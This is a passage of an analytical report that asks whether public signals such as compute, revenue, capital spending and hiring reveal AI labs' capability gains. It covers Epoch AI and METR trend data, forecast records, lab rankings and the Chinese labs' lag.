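A shortage of chips is harder to rule out, because Anthropic probably wouldn't have rented so much expensive short-term compute if it had chips to spare. Its total compute bill rose by 77%, much faster than its revenue, and revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.07 to $1.71. The fall may mean that a shortage wasn't the only problem, since the extra compute should otherwise have brought in sales at something like the old rate. But much of the increase in the bill came from higher prices, and Anthropic may have used some of the new capacity for research, which could also explain the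 fall.

Judging by the run-rates, the slowdown seems to have begun before the third quarter. Monthly growth fell from about 50% in the spring to an average of 13% between May and the end of July. Sustaining growth of 144% a quarter would have required third-quarter revenue of $28 billion, which would have been extraordinary for any company. Most of the slowdown therefore probably came from the end of an exceptional burst of adoption, with competition and prices slowing growth further in August and September. Even then, Anthropic grew about as fast as OpenAI, from a much larger base.

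An outsider who calculated monthly growth from the announcements could have seen the slowdown in early September, when the $65 billion figure was public, two months before Anthropic filed its quarterly results. The recovery also showed up first in the run-rates. Monthly growth returned to 14% in October, after Anthropic launched new versions of Fable and Mythos on September 1. Mowshowitz had predicted a recovery before the October figure came out. The faster growth is consistent with better models bringing in revenue, but the end of summer could also explain it.

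The filing that disclosed the slower quarter also contains the best evidence that research hadn't slowed. In it, Rijo reports, Anthropic said that it might imminently meet its own safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic based this on internal estimates and on what it expected from future models, which weren't yet bringing in revenue because customers couldn't buy them.

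## Do the traces rise when AI capability rises?

A single lab's sales, staff or compute can jump for reasons unrelated to its models, such as a price cut or a data centre opening late. These causes partly cancel out across the industry, so industry-wide figures are a fairer test of whether money, chips and hiring move with capability.

### Growth rates side by side

Some trends come as yearly growth and others as doubling times. To convert between them:

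growth per year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The biggest cloud companies' capital spending on buildings and equipment was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the full year, which would require growth of about 14% a quarter, or 70% a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing faster. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

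| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by the biggest cloud companies | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| World AI compute, 2025 | about 3-fold | 7–8 months |
| OpenAI's compute, 2024 and 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months |
| METR's time horizon, 2019–2025 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| METR's time horizon, November 2026 | 10-fold | 3.6 months |

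World compute is still growing faster than quarterly chip sales because sales surged in 2023, when the existing stock of chips was small. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in world compute will gradually fall towards that rate. The ECI isn't in the table because it rises by a number of points a year, not by a percentage.

### Why matching curves prove little

Any two quantities that grow steadily will be almost perfectly correlated, whether or not one affects the other, so a correlation between compute and capability does not by itself show that more compute raises capability. During 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's compute doubled about twice a year and the best ECI score rose by about 15.5 points a year, or nearly 8 points for every doubling of compute. Anthropic's workforce has been growing about 2.7-fold a year, and the same arithmetic gives about 11 points for every doubling of its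 staff.

Matching growth rates can also be a coincidence. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year. METR's time horizon is growing at the same rate, but this doesn't show that a longer horizon creates a proportional demand for tokens.

Changes in the speed of growth provide a stricter test. If compute drives capability, a year of unusually fast compute growth should lead to unusually fast capability gains, after the months it takes to install the chips and train models on them. Two steady trends can't produce that pattern. But clear changes in speed are rare, so there are very few cases to examine.

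### The acceleration of April 2024

Epoch AI identified the best case by analysing 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new ECI record and fitted two connected straight lines to them, testing 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point. The lines fit best when they met on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

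The speed-up is fairly well supported, but its size and date are uncertain. In 2,000 random resamplings of the data, two lines scored better than one 90% of the time on AIC, a standard measure that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity, and about 80% of the time on BIC, which penalised complexity more heavily here. The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so the change may have been gradual. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

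A simple calculation shows how large a change in compute would have been needed. Suppose the ECI rises by a fixed number of points each time compute doubles. To make the ECI rise 1.85 times as fast, compute would have to double 1.85 times as often. World compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and

3.3^1.85 ≈ 9

so it would have had to start growing about ninefold a year. None of the traces shows anything close to that.

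| Trace | 2023 | From 2024 | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | about 6-fold a year | about 2.5-fold a year | Much slower |
| OpenAI's compute | No estimate | 4-fold in 2024 and again in 2025 | Steady since 2024 |
| Anthropic's staff | 85 to 300 | about 3-fold in 2024, then 2.7-fold a year | Slower |
| OpenAI's staff | 375 to 770 | 2.2-fold a year | Little change |
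| Capital spending | Probably below the later rate | about 70% a year | Probably faster |

Growth in chip sales dropped sharply at about the time AI capability began to improve faster. Epoch AI attributes the 2023 surge in sales to the demand that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Chips sold in 2023 could still have caused the acceleration after a delay, since labs would have been training models on them in 2024. But a single year's surge should have produced only a temporary burst of progress, and the fast pace has lasted. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is 12 points in ten months, or about 14.5 a year, more than two years after growth in chip sales slowed.

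Capital spending is the only trace that may have sped up when AI capability did. It has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, an average of roughly 60% a year, so it must have grown more slowly than 70% for part of that period. But money spent in spring 2024 could hardly have improved the models of that time, because much of it went on unfinished data centres. The success of earlier models more likely caused the extra spending.

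The evidence on hiring is poor. Staff figures come from press reports with irregular dates, and there is no public archive of the labs' job postings from 2024 to show whether they suddenly wanted more researchers. Total headcount gives no sign of an acceleration.

### Were reasoning models responsible?

Epoch AI points out that the acceleration roughly coincided with two changes in how labs build models. Labs began to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. They also began to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

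Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this explanation by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures.

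The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. The other three measures consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. This contrast supports the explanation, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change.

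The dates fit less well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on September 12, 2024, five months after the best estimate for the date of the acceleration and more than three weeks after the end of the 90% interval. The method may explain part of this gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet. Such a fit can't show a sudden jump, so it starts rising early instead.

But scores had already begun to rise before o1-preview. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and 13 months later an updated GPT-4 Turbo held the record with only 127.3. Then in May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was not a reasoning model, reached 132.3, though the size of that step is doubtful because the score's interval runs from 125.2 to 134.0. In September o1-mini, a smaller model released alongside o1-preview, set a record of 136.4. A larger step came in December, when the full o1 reached 142.3.

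Part of the April acceleration therefore seems to be the end of a lull after GPT-4, while reasoning models probably explain most of what followed. Epoch AI can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning and giving models more compute for each answer, because labs introduced both within a few months of each other. Labs could adopt either method on chips they already had. An outsider who judged progress by chip sales would have expected a slowdown in 2024, when labs found a better way to use their chips.

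### METR's November 2026 results

METR published a second report of faster progress on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. METR needed harder tasks to measure this, having warned in May that its old set was unreliable above 16 hours. The old set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

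A doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the seven months METR first reported for 2019–2025, but the speedup is smaller when compared with later estimates. Progress had already sped up by 2025, and ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated a doubling time of 135 days, or about four and a half months, for that year in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The new rate is 23% faster than that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's earlier plot, which would make the increase only 11%.

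An increase of 11% could come from the choice of method or tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could more than double or halve them. The ECI shows no new acceleration either. Its recent rise of 14.5 points a year corresponds to the time horizon doubling about every four months, at five points per doubling.

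Public models in 2026 mostly continued the fast trend that began in 2024, perhaps with a modest further increase in pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR separately studied Anthropic's internal data and found a much larger increase, to about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

Outsiders can't confirm or rule out a modest increase from the traces. If compute alone were responsible, a lab's compute would have to grow about 4.7- to 5.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, and outside estimates of a lab's total compute are too imprecise to tell those rates apart. Capital spending was still on its earlier trend at the start of 2026. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown in the growth of chip sales, but they aren't statistically significant.

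Other inputs have grown faster than chip counts. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute could therefore support nearly 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has grown faster still.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that recent progress sped up because AI was doing more of the research and because reinforcement learning made gains easier to find. Neither cause requires a lab to buy more chips or hire more people. If Davidson is right, the traces could look ordinary during a large acceleration.

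### Which capability is speeding up?

The conclusion also depends on whether the time horizon is a good measure of speed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models made most of the easier gains between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, with one of about 30 minutes. Gains since then have been harder, so the 40% acceleration in METR's figures probably understates how much progress sped up.

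Other evidence suggests that the time horizon exaggerates progress on ordinary work. METR's November tests included some that need judgement, and models did badly on them. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal measurement and 41 times as long as Google's.

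Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October 2026. Four months is a short period, and real projects are harder to time than test tasks. But METR finds that agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically. Steady growth in compute may be a better guide to AI's usefulness in messy work than to its scores on well-defined problems.

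### Forecasting money and chips

The traces are fairly predictable. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the biggest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion on capital in the first quarter, and they spent $156.1 billion, less than 1% more. A forecast of no change from the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been 10% too low. Projecting one quarter ahead is not very hard, though, because companies plan construction long in advance and often tell investors how much they expect to spend.

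Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* forecast the whole AI build-up to 2027. A year later, a numerical check compared its trends with public data up to June 2025.

| Measure | Essay's trend for 2025 | Public data to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| World investment in AI | about $300 billion | about $320 billion planned by four companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips shipped | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
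| Share of the most advanced output of TSMC, the main chip manufacturer | about 15% | 6–7% |
| Largest single training cluster | 300,000 H100-class chips | 100,000–150,000 |
| AI's share of US electricity | about 3% | 2.3–2.9%, including power contracted for later |
| Leading company's AI revenue, early 2025 | $10 billion a year | $13 billion a year (Microsoft) |

The check's conclusion that the forecasts had mostly held up is somewhat generous. The forecast for total investment was about right, but the largest cluster was a third to a half of the predicted size, and AI's share of TSMC's output was less than half. The electricity figure counts power that data centres weren't yet using.

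In June 2025, the essay's revenue forecast of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 looked like its weakest. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that rate by July 2026, although neither did so alone.

The check was a much weaker test of the link to capability. Aschenbrenner expected better algorithms to multiply the effect of compute by about 3.2 each year, and improvements made after the main training run to do the same. The check's estimates ranged from 1.6-fold to 6-fold for algorithms and from 1.6-fold to 8-fold for the later improvements. With ranges that wide, almost any result would have counted as a success. The essay's main claim about capability, that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027, can't be judged yet.

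### Forecasting capability

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions by AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events). Todd also scored *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely rapid progress published in 2025. Measuring the errors as lengths of time makes revenue forecasts comparable with capability forecasts.

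| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July | At least 5 months too slow |
| Largest AI company's revenue (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic passed this in April or May | 4–5 months too slow |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April | 8 months too slow |
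| LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding benchmark (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | More than a year too slow |
| FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (Todd) | 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | More than 3 years too slow |

The revenue forecasts were off by months, but some of the capability forecasts were off by years, and the largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Not every revenue forecast was too low. Todd's own median forecast for the leading labs' combined revenue was $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which now looks too high.

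Todd attributes many of the slow forecasts to uncertainty about the 2024 acceleration. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. Better data on chips or spending would not have shown whether it would last, since neither had changed in a way that explained the acceleration.

Extrapolating from past capability has sometimes worked well. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used past doubling times to predict that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). But METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

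Reasoning from larger inputs could also lead forecasters to expect too much. In early 2025, ryan_greenblatt saw good arguments that much bigger training runs and more reinforcement learning could produce an 8-hour horizon by August. Labs scaled up both, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes.

The *AI 2027* scenario shows how far revenue and capability can diverge. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, had raised that estimate to about 75% by July. Anthropic's revenue in September was about 70% higher than the scenario predicted for the largest company. Someone who checked only revenue would have concluded that AI was ahead of the scenario, when it was behind on most measures.

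## Do the labs with the largest traces have the best models?

Many people who follow the industry's growth mainly want to know which lab is ahead. If compute is a good guide to that, the labs with the most compute at the end of 2025 should have had the best models in 2026, after they had time to train on it.

### Ranking the five richest labs

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. Its rankings from April and November 2026 show change over time. The ECI provides a second measure for June, about six months after the compute estimates.

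| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (H100e) | Intelligence Index, April 2026 | ECI, June 2026 (90% interval) | Intelligence Index, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Joint 1st (57) | 161.3 (158.4–170.3) | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Joint 1st (57) | 155.1 (152.5–163.0) | 3rd |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 3rd (53) | 161.0 (158.2–169.2) | 1st |
| Meta's lab | 1.00 million | 4th (52) | 154.6 (151.1–162.4) | 4th or 5th |
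| SpaceXAI | 615,000 (since revised to 635,000) | 5th (below 52) | 148.9 (146.2–155.3) | 4th or 5th |

The April scores come from LabIndex, which placed Meta's new Muse Spark fourth in the world. In mid-November Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Only the ranks can be compared across the two dates, because Artificial Analysis replaced its tests in the autumn. Raschka (2026) warns that differences between versions of the index can come from the new tests as well as from the models.

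A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

In June, the compute and ECI rankings differ only in that DeepMind and Anthropic swap places. The squared differences in rank therefore add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120 = 0.9. The correlation for April is 0.97, allowing for the tie. For November it is 0.7 if Meta was ahead of SpaceXAI and 0.6 if it wasn't.

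Those numbers are weaker evidence than they sound, because five labs can be ordered in only 120 ways. A random order would reach 0.9 or more about 4% of the time and 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

The June result also depends on OpenAI's 0.3-point lead over Anthropic on the ECI. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that month, ProPakistani reported that it was one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in, and its later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead. If Anthropic were first, the June correlation would be 0.7.

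The compute ranks are no more certain. If DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI, and Meta's lab more than Anthropic, the June correlation would fall to 0.5. If Anthropic had more than DeepMind, which the intervals also allow, it would rise to 1.

The compute a lab uses matters far more than the compute its parent company owns. Ranking the five labs by ownership puts Google and Meta first and OpenAI and Anthropic last, and this ranking has a correlation of about −0.6 with the June scores.

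### Meta and Llama 4

At the end of 2024, after a huge chip build-up, Meta's AI lab had an estimated 248,000 H100e, more than Anthropic had. Its next major release, Llama 4, came out in April 2025 and was a disappointment. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning the largest version, Behemoth. It then set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, which spent nine months building a model, Muse Spark, from scratch.

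Muse Spark matched Llama 4 Maverick's abilities with a tenth of the compute, according to LabIndex. The chips Meta already had in 2025 could therefore have produced a much better model, so its main problem that year was probably its methods.

Meta's chip fleet did become useful later. In February 2026 the company's best public model was more than a year and a half behind the leading trend on the ECI. Its Muse Spark model, released in April, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had four months earlier. An outsider who saw Meta's chips in 2024 as a sign of a coming advance would have been right about the company's potential but at least a year too early.

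The 1.0 million H100e in the table already excludes the chips Meta uses to choose posts and advertisements. People often cite those chips to explain Meta's weak models, and they do account for the gap between its total fleet and its results, but not for why the lab trailed Anthropic with nearly as much compute. Timing is a better explanation. Epoch AI describes a sharp shift towards frontier AI in late 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg personally courted researchers and promised the new lab "industry-leading levels of compute". By December the lab may have had many of its chips for only a few months.

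### SpaceXAI's enormous training runs

SpaceXAI, by contrast, used most of its chips for its own models, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that it trained individual models with more compute than any rival is known to have used.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's confidence in the compute figure | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
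| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 139 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 139 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 150 |

Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a week apart. Grok 3 used more than ten times as much compute but scored about three points lower. The comparison between Grok 4 and GPT-5 is similar, although both compute figures are rough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably used their compute inefficiently.

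More chips didn't fix this quickly. Grok 4.3 Beta, released in April 2026, still scored slightly below GPT-5, which was eight months older. In May SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, with about 300,000 H100e, nearly half of xAI's fleet at the end of 2025. SpaceX may have decided that Colossus 2 would be enough for Grok, or that it could earn more by renting the chips to a rival than by running its own models on them. Either way, an outsider who had counted those chips towards Grok's future would have overestimated the compute available for it.

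### GPT-5 and the size of a training run

Outsiders misjudged GPT-5 in a different way from Llama 4. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 was the better model, although Epoch AI estimated that it used less training compute. OpenAI probably gained more from extra reinforcement learning than it would have from training a bigger model.

OpenAI's fleet more than quadrupled that year. Anyone who expected a better model from this was right, but anyone who expected a bigger training run was wrong. A rough calculation shows why a fleet reveals so little about the size of a run:

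days of the whole fleet = training compute ÷ (H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × share of peak speed × 86,400)

If chips in training reach a third of their peak speed, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024, about 384,000 H100e, could have done all of GPT-5's training in about three days. Training Grok 4 would have taken xAI's whole fleet of 203,000 H100e about 43 days. Real training runs use part of a fleet for months, and both labs were adding chips, but those details can't explain such a large difference.

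Most of a lab's research compute goes to experiments, as Epoch AI found for OpenAI in 2024, so a lab can double its computing capacity without making its final training run any larger. A lab with the equivalent of a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. A large new cluster is therefore better evidence that a lab will try more ideas than that it will soon train one giant model.

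### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

Anthropic had about 32% less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, but it had the top public model in November 2026. It probably hadn't caught up on compute by then, because rough estimates for late 2026 still put OpenAI considerably ahead.

Part of the answer may be how each lab used its chips. Epoch AI says that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, while OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving around a billion users. If Anthropic's research share was 60–70%, it had about 710,000–830,000 H100e for research, compared with roughly 870,000 at OpenAI. That would narrow Anthropic's disadvantage in research compute to 4–18%, which better methods could easily make up.

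The answer also depends on what a test measures. In September Epoch AI put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether AI agents can prepare tax work from a client's records. Claude models took the first three places, and the best passed 10.8% of attempts. Meta's best model passed 6%, SpaceXAI's 5%, OpenAI's 4.8% and Google's 3.2%. On that test alone, the rank correlation with compute is −0.5, though the differences among the lower four labs are small.

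Leads are also short. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year, but no model since has led for even four months, according to Epoch AI. In February, Google led the Intelligence Index by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google was back in first place in late October, when LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* listed Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon at 59.4, just ahead of a Claude model. Fable 5.2 overtook it within weeks. Compute changes over months and years, so it can't explain a lead that moves between labs every few weeks. Release dates explain much of that movement.

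### Chinese labs: a tenth of the compute, a few months behind

Judging labs by their compute works least well for Chinese labs. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on the ECI in June 2026, nearly four points more than SpaceXAI's best model at the time. The two scores' intervals overlap, but SpaceXAI should have been well ahead if compute alone determined the scores.

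The size of China's lag depends on the measure:

| Comparison | Lag | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind US models, ECI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | 2023 to about January 2026 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a similar ECI | 6 months | May 2026 |
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones, ECI | 4 months on average | January to about May 2026 |
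| Best open-weight model (Z.ai's GLM-5.3) behind closed ones, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |

Open-weight models are those that anyone can download, and the best are mostly Chinese. Along with the four-month lag, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, which is more than six months of progress at the recent pace of about 15 points a year. According to Epoch AI, developers of open-weight models may also tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make the true gap larger. The gap looked smaller on a different index in July, when Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, within three points of Claude Fable 5.

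The lag is so short partly because knowledge spreads between labs. Researchers publish methods, change employers and talk to each other, and a lab that knows a result is possible can work out how to reproduce it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had its own, R1, by January 2025. R1 took about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI tentatively estimates for o1. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

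Epoch AI doubts that copying methods alone can make up for a tenfold gap in compute. The richer labs can copy DeepSeek's published ideas too, and the gap remains if both sides use them. Copying also takes experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy methods without testing them.

Training on a rival's outputs helps the poorer lab more. A lab collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate them, which is loosely called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. About 4 billion tokens were enough to pass on much of R1's reasoning ability to other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But small models can't absorb everything. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model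 with 32 billion parameters (adjustable internal values) scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

If that is right, US labs did some of the computing behind Chinese models. A Chinese lab's next model then depends partly on what US labs could train several months earlier, which outsiders could not learn from the Chinese lab's own contracts and data centres. The lag could also grow if US labs kept their best models private, because Chinese labs could not collect those models' outputs.

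Chinese labs may look more efficient than they are because outsiders haven't counted all of their compute. The labs can rent chips through overseas cloud companies, and smugglers bring others into China despite US export controls. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Nobody has shown which labs used them.

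Revenue also exaggerates the gap between Chinese and American models. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. An outsider who knew only the revenue and compute figures would probably have guessed that Chinese models were years behind.

### The case for compute

Compute still matters. Epoch AI (2025) designed the ECI to compare frontier models with models that used 100,000 times less training compute, and across a range that wide, compute and capability are strongly correlated. Some of the correlation comes from time, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. DeepSeek-R1, released 22 months after GPT-4, scored 13 points higher with a fifth of the compute.

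Comparing models that one company releases together avoids most of that problem. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the ECI, the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 145.8, and the smallest, GPT-5 nano, scored 140.9. OpenAI had the same knowledge when it made all three, so most of the difference in scores probably comes from scale.

This effect is hard to see among the five richest labs because they have similar amounts of compute. A 100,000-fold range is nearly 17 doublings, while OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, or about one and a half doublings. Differences in methods, timing and the split between research and serving can easily outweigh a gap that small.

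The record so far supports a stronger claim, that no lab without a large fleet has held the frontier for long. Epoch AI found that every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 came from the United States. The models that have set records since GPT-4 include some from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, the three labs with the most compute at the end of 2025. Many labs with less compute have tried, including Mistral in France and at least half a dozen in China, but none appears to have led even briefly.

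Anthropic in 2024 comes closest to an exception. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the lead that June, according to the account ProPakistani repeats, and OpenAI's o1-mini set a new record in September. Six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's release, Anthropic still had only about half as much compute as OpenAI or DeepMind, and less than Meta's lab. This case is doubtful, though, because Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released a month before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores slightly higher in another version of the index.

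The words "for long" also make the claim easy to satisfy, because no lab of any size has kept one model on top for more than a few months since GPT-4. A small lab that took the lead might not stay small, because customers and investors would soon pay for more chips. Anthropic's compute grew several-fold in 2025, so it was no longer an exception when it led again in 2026.

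## Combining the traces for one lab, and what they missed

Comparing labs can't show whether any one of them has sped up. For Anthropic, outsiders can now check whether the traces would have shown a speedup. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, used internal data to estimate how fast the company was improving its models. A fair test of the traces uses only what outsiders could have known before the report came out, for example on September 1, 2026.

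### The evidence on September 1

Some of the best evidence wasn't yet public on September 1. Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, and Epoch AI's detailed compute totals, the $517 billion press tally of contracts and the $3.4 billion generator sale all appeared during September. The $65 billion run-rate was in the press by early September, but possibly not by the 1st, so a careful outsider had to do without it too.

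Outsiders could still estimate Anthropic's compute in two ways. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the company had at least 1 million H100e at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's memo implied about 1.2 million. Epoch AI also expected Anthropic's compute to grow about fourfold during 2026. At that pace, it would grow about 2.5-fold in eight months, to 2.5–3.0 million H100e.

The estimate from spending was lower. Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute bill would double from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. The second-quarter rate equals $24 billion a year, enough for 1.6–2.6 million H100e at $1.05–1.70 an hour. The two methods are not fully independent, because the $1.05 price comes from dividing Anthropic's 2025 spending by a fleet size taken from OpenAI's memo. A range of 1.6–3.0 million was about as narrow as the evidence allowed.

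The outsider could then compare each trace with three hypotheses:

- Steady progress: Anthropic's models were improving at the same pace as in 2024 and most of 2025.
- Faster progress in products: the pace had risen, and customers could already use most of the gains.
- Faster progress inside: the pace had risen, but most of the gains were in models the company hadn't released.

| Trace | Reading on September 1 | Likely error | Steady | In products | Inside |
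|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 13 gigawatts announced | 8 gigawatts are upper limits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Working compute | 1.6–3.0 million H100e | A factor of about 1.4 either way | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Buildings | About 800,000 H100e at New Carlisle and Colossus 1 | Leaves out every other site | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Job postings | 31% sales, 12% research | Six months old | Fits | Fits | Fits |
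| Run-rate | $47 billion in May, up from $9 billion in December | 10–15%, and nearly four months old | Surprising | Expected | Surprising |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.60 in the first quarter, $1.80 in the second | Partly leaked forecasts | Fits | Fits | Slightly surprising |
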